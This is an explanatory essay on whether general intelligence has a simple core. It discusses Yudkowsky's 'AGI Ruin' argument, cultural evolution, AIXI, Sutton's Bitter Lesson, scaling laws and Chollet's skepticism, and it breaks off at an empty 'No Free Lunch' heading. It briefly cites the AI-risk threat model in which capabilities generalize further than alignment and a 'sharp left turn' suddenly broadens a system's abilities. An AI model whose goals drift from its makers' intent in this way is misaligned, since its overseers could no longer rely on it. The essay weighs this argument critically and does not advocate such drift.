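# Does general intelligence have a simple core? Scaling, the Bitter Lesson and the skeptics

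## What the claim says and the case for it

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve many kinds of problems, including kinds a system was not shaped or trained for. Humans have a good deal of it, since the same species builds kayaks, drafts contracts and calculates the orbits of planets. Researchers disagree about why a single system can do so many unrelated things. It may have many separate skills, or one compact structure, a "simple core", may underlie them all. The answer affects how hard artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to build and how suddenly its abilities might broaden.

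Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in item 22 of his June 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that "there's a relatively simple core structure that explains why complicated cognitive machines work". He says this is why general intelligence exists, instead of "a lot of unrelated special-purpose solutions", and why humans can walk on the Moon. He also argues that alignment, meaning getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, has no such core, so abilities will carry over to new situations further than good goals will. People who find it plausible that intelligence has a simple core often point to Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" and to the scaling laws of language models. François Chollet is a prominent critic of the idea.

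### The vocabulary of item 22

Much of Yudkowsky's wording comes from machine learning. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets their values. The network makes a prediction, such as the next word in a text, and a formula turns the error into a single number called the loss. One common formula takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct word, so a probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of one half gives about 0.69. Gradient descent then calculates whether a tiny increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this process an enormous number of times.

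A problem is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the examples the system trained on. Sometimes the difference is trivial. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because the same skill works for both. Doing physics with a brain that evolved for foraging requires generalizing much further, and he thinks the most ambitious tasks require generalizing that far. Nobody could feasibly make a million failed attempts at building advanced nanotechnology just to train a system on them, so a system that succeeds must get its abilities from somewhere else.

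Yudkowsky calls both gradient descent and natural selection "outer optimization" because they repeatedly alter a system from outside and keep what scores better. They produce trained networks and brains, which he grants are "complicated cognitive machines". But he argues that once outer optimization has gone far enough, its product becomes a "powerful inner optimizer", a system that itself searches for actions leading to some result, and that its abilities then extend to new problems.

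According to the item, the core also "relates generically to low-entropy high-structure environments". Entropy measures unpredictability. A series of fair coin tosses has maximum entropy, so no mechanism can predict the next toss better than chance. The physical world is more predictable. The same law of gravitation applies to a dropped stone and the Moon, and copper will conduct electricity tomorrow as it does today. A method for finding and using regularities will therefore be useful in places where nobody has yet tried it. "Generically" means that the core is suited to structure in general rather than to a particular piece of it, such as which plants are edible.

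### What might be simple

The word "simple" could describe any of these:

- The learning procedure, meaning the method that turns experience into abilities. Gradient descent fits in a few lines of code.
- The learned mechanism, meaning what a trained system actually does inside when it solves a problem. A compact mechanism would use the same few operations to plan a route and to prove a theorem.
- The contents, meaning the particular facts, concepts and skills that a mind holds.

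Yudkowsky's essay most directly supports a compact learned mechanism, because he locates the core in what the outer process produces. He also calls that process simple, so he accepts a short learning procedure. Nothing in the essay suggests that the contents are simple. He describes the insides of current networks as "giant inscrutable matrices" and expects GPT-3's thoughts to be very alien.

Two things blur this distinction. First, the human brain is both a product of natural selection and a learner, so if selection found a good way of learning, then in our case the learned mechanism is itself a learning procedure. Second, a structure can explain why machines work without being a part that anyone could remove and inspect. Thermodynamics explains why every heat engine works, though real engines are full of valves and gaskets. On this looser reading, a messy network would not refute item 22,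 but the claim also becomes harder to test.

### The case from human evolution

Yudkowsky's most persuasive evidence is that humans succeed at sciences evolution never selected for. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced on the savannah, and understanding the spectra of stars helped with neither. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, put this first among his own reasons in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023). He defines general intelligence as "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc." (category theory is a very abstract branch of mathematics), even though evolution never selected for either. A follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, gives examples of what selection did act on, such as avoiding poisonous berries and winning over powerful coalitions. If the brain were a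 bundle of separate solutions to problems like these, its success in each science would be a separate lucky accident, whereas one shared mechanism could account for all of them.

Bensinger also gives a reason to expect the mechanism to be general. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, considers only sequences of board positions, and its shortcuts for ignoring bad lines of play can be specific to Go. The physical world contains far too much detail to simulate, so someone reasoning about it has to pick a level of detail and ignore nearly everything else. They must do this for so many kinds of problem that the rules for picking have to be general. But he cautions that human brains "aren't perfectly general" and that having the mental machinery for physics is different from knowing any physics.

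Yudkowsky argues in item 21 that an outer process should find such a mechanism because questions about how the world is, and how to find out, have "a single answer, or a single bucket of answers". A wrong belief produces wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects the belief. It corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs in the same way, so training pushes towards the truth from any starting point. This is a good argument that capable systems will converge, but a weaker one that they will converge on something compact. A big enough collection of separate, accurate habits would also have a low loss on familiar problems, and would fall behind only on unfamiliar ones.

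Yudkowsky's best illustration of what he means by a core is the arithmetic comparison in item 24. A system is trained on arithmetic problems until its machinery reflects what they have in common, and someone then tries to make it answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. This would be easy in a memorised table of sums, where changing one entry doesn't affect the others. In a system that really adds, the steps that produce 444 also handle 222 + 223 and every other sum, so the false answer has to be a patch, and Yudkowsky expects such patches to break on problems far from the training examples. The choice of arithmetic favours his claim, though, because addition is already known to have a short general method, and whether scientific reasoning has one is in dispute.

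### How much of it is culture?

Yudkowsky himself calls human evolution "our one data point". A single case cannot show which of the many things that set humans apart explains our success, and the leading alternative to a special mechanism is culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that humans may be smarter than other animals, but nobody is nearly smart enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat. In *Culture*, Boyd gives the example of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which set out in 1845. All 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. They had the same kind of brain as the Central Inuit but lacked the know-how that had let the Inuit raise children in the region for at least 700 years.

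Some of that know-how would be hard for a clever individual to discover alone. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Joseph Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it safe, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do slow harm, so a sensible cook who skipped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong. The tradition therefore survives only if people follow it even when their own reasoning suggests that a step is unnecessary.

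Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, turned this into an argument about AI. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly broaden.) In most species, he says, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small step of genetic change. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope concludes that human breadth came from a widening stock of "training data", not from a small change to the brain's architecture. On this account, the Moon landing is mostly evidence of accumulated knowledge, plus a learning procedure good enough to absorb it.

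A reply titled *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes the history. Animals have many ways to pass on what they learn, including parental teaching and imitation. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two brain regions are "mirror" neurons, which fire both when the animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. If animals could already pass on what they learned, the start of cultural transmission cannot fully explain the human jump. But the reply doesn't support Yudkowsky's inference either, because it concludes that nobody knows what caused the jump and shares Pope's doubts about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution.

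An experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) gives some idea of how individual reasoning and culture combine. Students had 45 minutes to discover the tools and materials for a virtual totem pole by combining six basic resources. Some worked alone and some in groups of six who could see one another's discoveries. Simple bots played the same game by trying combinations at random.

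| Players | Mean score alone | Mean score in groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 181 | 1,461 |
| Random bots | 51 | 99 |

Sharing discoveries multiplied the human score by eight but only about doubled that of the bots. Even isolated humans scored almost twice as high as groups of bots. In their first trial, 60 people working alone tried only 20 of the 209 possible combinations between them, because they had ideas about what might work. Random bots are a weak comparison, and Derex and Boyd expect a smaller human advantage on tasks where cause and effect are harder to see. Still, the result fits a simulation in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020), where the best populations on hard tasks consisted of very intelligent individuals who seldom innovated and mostly recombined what others had found.

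So culture is probably responsible for most of what a modern astrophysicist knows, but it can build up only if people learn well enough. They must also be very general learners, since the same infant can grow up to master seal hunting or tax law. The human case supports Yudkowsky on both points. It is much weaker evidence that the learner is *simple* inside, because a brain with many specialised parts and a strong talent for learning from other people would have produced the same history.

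### A short definition of an ideal agent

Mathematics offers a different kind of support. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a measure Chollet rejects. They start from an informal definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. Its score is

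Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, capped at 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 counts as a wrong answer on intelligence tests.

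A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. In the alternation game, the agent earns 2^(−k) in round k if it switches from its previous action. On the playground slide, resting at the bottom earns only 2^(−k−4), while climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns 2^(−k). The third environment is chess. The program lengths are invented and much shorter than real ones, to keep the arithmetic easy.

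| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Chess machine's reward | General learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Slide | 5 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4096 | 1 | 0 |

Outside chess, the chess machine repeats one action, so it never alternates and always rests at the bottom of the slide. The learner wastes some early rounds exploring and is hopeless at chess. Multiplying and adding gives the chess machine 9/4096, about 0.002, and the learner 9/256, about 0.035, which is sixteen times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise say that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is superb at one complex task but ranks very low on their scale.

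The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. In the toy world, it would begin by treating alternation as four times as probable as the slide and 512 times as probable as chess. It would choose the actions with the highest expected reward under those odds and rule out each environment that didn't match what it then observed. AIXI does this with all possible programs. Hutter (2012) defines the whole agent in a single line in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The definition can be this short because it contains no knowledge of any particular world. "All programs" already covers every possible regularity, and the agent uses its experience to select among them. Hutter sees no reason in principle why ideal rational behaviour should lack a simple description, though he expects any model of human intelligence to be messy.

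Nobody can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for an environment means checking the shorter candidates, some of which run forever, and no general method can tell which ones those are. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a limited version that considers only programs up to l bits long and allows each of them time t. Its computing time grows as t·2^l, so programs of just 100 bits would take around 10³⁰ times t. Perfect chess also has a short definition, which is to follow every line of play to the end and choose the best move. That definition doesn't show how simple a good practical player is, because it leaves out the methods such a player needs to avoid the full search. Hutter also reports that a rough approximation of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small version of poker without being given the rules. This is encouraging, but learning these games is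 still far from doing science.

Even the ideal agent is simple only relative to a choice of programming language. In a language where "chess" is a one-bit command, chess has a weight of 1/2, and the chess machine beats the learner by about fourteen to one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved more generally that AIXI can score close to the minimum with an unlucky choice of language. One of their constructions makes the agent believe that any departure from some arbitrary routine leads to zero reward forever, so it never departs and never finds out otherwise. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged the problem and hoped that natural choices of language would make little difference to very capable agents.

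Legg found a further obstacle, for predictors that a computer can run, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* For any such predictor, one can build a sequence in which every term is the opposite of what it predicts. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each answer. So a predictor that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. This rules out a simple, runnable, fully universal core, but not the core Yudkowsky proposes. He restricts his claim to environments with a lot of structure, and Legg's sequences are built specifically to defeat the predictor. Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences, such as an arbitrarily long random string repeated forever. The theorem doesn't settle how far a simple method can get in the real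 world.

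## The Bitter Lesson, transformers and scaling laws

The history of AI research is a practical test of how far simple methods can get. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years, general methods that use a lot of computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He attributed this to computation getting steadily cheaper. With a fixed amount of computation, researchers can improve a system only by adding knowledge. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better.

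Sutton gives four examples. In chess, a computer using massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In the 1970s, statistical speech recognisers beat rivals that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but networks that learn what to look for now perform much better. Sutton says that built-in knowledge helped at first in each case but later held the field back.

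People quote his second point less often, though it matters more here. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and his examples include our ways of thinking about space, objects and other agents. He argues that researchers should stop looking for simple versions of these and build in only the methods that can discover them. So Sutton supports a simple learning procedure but denies that the contents are simple. He doesn't discuss whether the mechanism inside a trained system would be compact, the question Yudkowsky's claim most directly concerns. Anyone who cites the essay in support of Yudkowsky also has to argue that simple procedures tend to produce simple mechanisms.

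### Knowledge inside the winning programs

Sutton simplifies the history. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. For example, a rook is more valuable on a column with no pawn in the way, and Deep Blue gave it about half that bonus if the pawn in the way could capture an enemy pawn. Its designers thought this rule was critical in the second game of the match. AlphaZero later taught itself chess from the rules alone, as Sutton's lesson would predict, but Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten the same approach in 1997. He complains that when Sutton says general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, that could mean in 5 years or 100.

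Nielsen also mentions problems where human insight has done better than raw computation. In some particle physics simulations, ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless until researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Better algorithms have helped people factorise large numbers far more than faster chips have. Even the vision networks Sutton praises contain some human knowledge. They use convolution, which applies the same detector everywhere in an image because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, counted this as human ingenuity moved from the program's rules to the network's design.

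These are good objections to the lesson as advice about what to build next year, but they are weaker against the idea of a simple learning procedure. A symmetry is a short rule, and gradient descent plus a few short rules is still a short procedure. The factorisation example shows only that a general method isn't the best for every problem. A general intelligence could discover the specialised algorithm and then use it, as human mathematicians did.

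### Sutton on language models

Sutton is less sure than many people that "The Bitter Lesson" is an argument for large language models. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*), he replied that language models clearly use massive computation, but that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that imitating people could give a model a good starting point for trial and error, and noted that models trained this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world responds to its actions. He accepted that starting with human knowledge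 needn't be harmful in principle, but said that in practice it always had been.

Sutton also told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but if several solutions work, nothing in the algorithm favours one that generalizes well. He thinks current systems generalize because researchers keep adjusting them until they do. When only one solution works, the network finds it, but Sutton doesn't call that generalization. Yudkowsky's addition example is such a case, since a network too small to memorize every sum has to learn to add. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on how many real problems, like addition, have a single solution that works for both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

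Sutton made similar statements in 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes language models as both an example of his lesson and a counterexample to it. In July he left the programmer John Carmack's AI company to start his own (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). On a podcast about the new company, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimated that skilful use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He wants "a single design" that would grow into many different minds as each learned from its own experience.

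He still expects that design to be short. In the lecture that The Tech covered, he imagined a core architecture of "something like five pages of code". But he also said he couldn't yet show it working at a large scale, because neural networks that keep learning tend to lose old abilities or become unable to acquire new ones. His proposed fix adds to the procedure by giving each parameter its own learning speed, which the system must also learn, and by continually adding new random units to the network. All of this might fit in five pages, but nobody has built it. Sutton also told Patel that the Bitter Lesson describes one period of 70 years and may not apply to the next 70.

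### One design for many kinds of data

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for translating text. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then alternates two operations. In the first, called attention, the model scores how relevant every earlier position is to the current one and mixes in more information from positions with higher scores. Suppose the text so far is "The trophy doesn't fit in the case because it", and the scores at "it" are 2 for "trophy" and 0 for "case". If we leave out the other words, the model raises e to each score, which gives 7.4 and 1, and divides each result by their total. "Trophy" then supplies 88% of the information and "case" 12%. The second operation passes each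 position's numbers through a small neural network. A large model repeats both operations dozens of times, with different parameters each time.

These steps aren't specific to language, and researchers soon tried them on other kinds of data. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into small squares and treated each square as a token. Their transformer did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on up to 300 million. The convolutional networks' built-in knowledge about images helped when data was scarce, but more data made up for the transformer's lack of it, as Sutton would expect.

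The evidence from proteins is more mixed. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, relies on attention, but its designers also built in many components for handling three-dimensional geometry. Lin and colleagues at Meta (2023) trained a plainer transformer to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. It learned enough about structure for a second module to predict shapes, and larger versions led to better predictions.

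Using one design for many tasks is weaker evidence for a simple core of intelligence than having one network learn them all. MuZero, another DeepMind program, used one method to master Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of Atari games, but it trained a new network for each. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that this was a general framework for training *specialised* intelligences. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single transformer with one set of parameters on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning photographs and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. But it learned mostly by imitating examples of each task, so it could have stored many separate skills.

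Designs other than the transformer also improve with scale. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. It tested mostly pre-transformer designs and found the same kind of smooth curve in all four areas. Better designs lowered the error but hardly changed the slope. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) later gave convolutional networks as much computation as the best image transformers had received, and the two performed about equally well. Much of the generality therefore seems to come from training any large, flexible network by gradient descent on a lot of varied data, and the transformer itself is probably not the simple core.

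### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When nothing else held the models back, the loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the model's size by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor:

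L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16%, ten times the data by about 20% (an exponent of 0.095), and ten times the compute by about 11% (an exponent of 0.050). These returns diminish steeply, so halving the loss through compute takes about a million times as much of it.

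Kaplan and colleagues also found that a network's shape hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. For comparison, they trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary. The LSTMs matched the transformers on the first words of a passage but did worse on later ones, so some designs make better use of scale than others. When the researchers tested their transformers on books and Wikipedia instead of the web pages used in training, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell at about the same rate. This is a mild form of generalization, since books and web pages share most of their grammar and facts.

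Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected the advice that people had drawn from these curves. Kaplan's team had recommended spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team traced this partly to the training schedule. Training normally takes smaller and smaller steps towards the end, and Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length. Losses taken partway through a run were too high, because the steps had not yet shrunk, and this made training on less data look worse than it was. After training more than 400 models of their own, Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They fitted this formula:

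L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the cost of having a limited model and the third the cost of limited training. To test their conclusion, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula gives:

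| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0521 | 0.2511 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little, but its extra data lowers the loss by more. The net improvement is small, with the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rising from 13.6% to 14.4%. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. A small change in average loss can accompany a large change in ability, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities will improve.

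The coefficients themselves turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original team had rounded its coefficients too heavily and that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

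The new fit predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a gap less than half the size of the one the original fit predicted. The main advice still holds, because the new fit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70. But the estimate of the unavoidable loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82, so these formulas are an unreliable guide to how much room for improvement is left.

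### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Developers no longer aim only for the lowest loss per unit of training compute. Many train small models on more data than Chinchilla's rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. The curves for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, also describe a smaller part of training than they used to. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His prediction is about where the next gains will come from, so the old curves could still hold even if he is right.

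Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a pretrained model that it had rewarded mainly for correct final answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, and it began to write much longer chains of reasoning without being told to. This is good evidence that a simple learning procedure can work, although the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text.

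Reinforcement learning also has scaling curves, but their shape is different. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare training recipes. Success rates followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off, and early results predicted later ones well. Some details of a recipe affected only how fast the model improved, while others changed the level at which it stopped improving. The basic idea of rewarding success is simple, but how much a model improves depends on a good deal of human engineering.

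A model can also use more compute by reasoning for longer before it answers. This often helps with mathematics and programming, but Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which the models of the time did worse the longer they reasoned. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, and the models were more likely to get distracted by these details when they reasoned for longer. A completely general reasoning mechanism would presumably have learned to ignore them, though people get distracted too.

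### A smooth curve from many separate skills

Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed that a large number of unrelated skills can produce a smooth scaling law, so the smooth curve alone doesn't establish that one underlying ability is steadily growing. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

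Suppose that predicting text requires skill number k with a frequency proportional to 1/k². The first skill is needed four times as often as the second and a hundred times as often as the tenth. A network that has learned the first 10 skills still lacks the right skill about 5.8% of the time. That falls to about 0.6% with the first 100 skills and about 0.06% with the first 1,000. Each tenfold increase in skills cuts failures about tenfold, so failures follow a power law even though no two skills have anything in common. If the frequency with which skills are needed falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/k^1.076, and every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the result is Kaplan's 16% improvement for each tenfold increase in size.

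Michaud's team tested the idea by training small networks on many separate puzzles, some much more common than others. Each puzzle asked whether a particular handful of digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned individual puzzles quite suddenly, but the average loss across all puzzles fell smoothly. The team also looked for separate skills in real language models by grouping predictions that depended on similar changes to the parameters. Some groups had an obvious theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

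The model's simplest version doesn't fit the measured scaling laws very well. If the usefulness of the kth skill falls as 1/k^(1+a) and a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the loss falls with model size with exponent a, and with data with exponent a/(1+a), which is always smaller. Hoffmann's original fit roughly agrees, since its size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the published figure was 0.28. But the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues has a size exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, and they found 0.366. Kaplan's data exponent is also larger than his size exponent. Real skills probably differ in how much data and how many parameters they need, and some must build on others.

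Even so, the example shows that a smooth curve doesn't imply a single core. There could still be a core, because the skills near the top of the list could be very general. A network might first learn a compact method for spotting and continuing patterns, then thousands of narrow facts and habits, and its loss could still fall along the same smooth curve.

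## Chollet and other skeptics

François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a system can be very good at one thing without being able to learn anything else.

### Skill and intelligence

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have worked on other things. In the 1970s, many researchers expected a champion chess program to need those abilities too. After Deep Blue beat the world champion, they found that building a chess program had taught them very little about thinking.

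Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill by giving a system priors, meaning knowledge it has before it meets the task, or more training data. He illustrates the second with a hashtable, a lookup table in which a formula turns each input into the address of a stored answer. In his version, similar inputs lead to the same address. Suppose such a table plays a driving game and contains the entry "obstacle ten metres ahead on the left, steer right". It returns the same answer for an obstacle at eleven metres. With enough entries to cover every situation closely, it could beat any human at the game, but it would be useless if the rules changed. Adding entries improves its play but not its ability to handle unfamiliar situations, which depends only on the formula.

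In 2019 Chollet thought deep learning systems were much like this table. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beaten top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. This is weaker evidence about language models, which train on far more varied material than one game. Chollet acknowledged that later methods might generalize better, and he told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that he would change his mind about language models if they could adapt on the fly to truly novel tasks.

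He also distinguishes the process of intelligence from its products. An engineer who solves a puzzle and writes the solution as a program has shown intelligence, but the program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

### How general are people?

Chollet rejects two traditional pictures of the mind. In one, which he associates with evolutionary psychology and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the mind is a bundle of special-purpose programs. He replies that people acquire most of their skills during their lifetimes, including many unrelated to the problems that shaped the species. So he accepts the observation behind Yudkowsky's argument from evolution.

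Chollet thinks people start with certain assumptions, rather than as blank slates that can learn anything. They assume that objects hold together and don't vanish, that some objects are agents with goals, that small collections can be counted, and that space has a certain geometry. In his view, these assumptions are why people learn so quickly, but they also make human intelligence specialized.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to be better than average at swimming and jumping, so a statistician could extract a general fitness factor from the results, just as psychologists extract a general factor from intelligence tests. Human bodies evolved for running on the savannah, yet they can climb Everest and play basketball. But even the fittest person would die on the surface of Venus. The analogy also suggests that general intelligence may not have a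 simple core, since fitness depends on the heart, the lungs, the muscles and much else rather than on a single mechanism.

His best evidence for specialization comes from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. With a small number of points on a flat map, people quickly find nearly the best route. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. A program that checks every route could switch between the two tasks by changing one "less than" to "greater than". People apparently rely on perceptual abilities that evolved for finding their way around. They are also good at navigation and shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically helpless in four.

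These examples show the limits of unaided perception more clearly than the limits of thought. Mathematicians prove theorems about four-dimensional space using coordinates, and a programmer could write the farthest-point rule in a few minutes. Chollet grants that tools and cooperation make people more general, but he calls the gain incremental and says it still falls far short of universality. That is true, but the gain allowed a species of foragers to do four-dimensional geometry, which is the kind of success Yudkowsky's core is supposed to explain.

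Chollet argues that every intelligence has a limited scope. He therefore calls universal intelligence a "conceptually unsound" goal and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank all agents on one scale. If the brain ran a universal algorithm, building AI would mean finding that one algorithm. Chollet instead thinks researchers should choose a range of tasks, for now those that matter to humans, and build systems that learn efficiently within that range.

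### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what a system already knew and how much practice it had. His formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here ω is the value we place on a task and θ is the level of skill required. The sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The other three quantities are relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

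- P, for priors, is the fraction of that program that the system's starting knowledge already supplies.
- E, for experience, is the amount of new and relevant information that the system receives in practice.
- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the fraction that would still be missing if one had both the starting system and the shortest program that handles all the practice examples.

Suppose a veteran card player and a newcomer take up a new card game, and the shortest program for playing it well is 1,000 bits long. The veteran already has 500 relevant bits from similar games, and the newcomer has 100. Each gets 400 more from practice and has to generalize to supply the rest. Both reach the required standard, and we set ω and θ to 1.

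| Learner | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Newcomer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The two play equally well, but the newcomer's score is nine times as high. If the newcomer had only a 50% chance of reaching the standard, its score would fall to 0.5. A lookup table covering every possible situation would score zero, however well it played, because the test would contain nothing new.

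Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, for the same reason that nobody can run AIXI. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, including his own ARC-AGI puzzles, and doesn't insist that it is the only correct definition. The formula also doesn't specify what an efficient learner looks like inside, and it hardly penalizes a system for being large and complicated, as long as the extra material isn't knowledge of the task.

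### No Free Lunch

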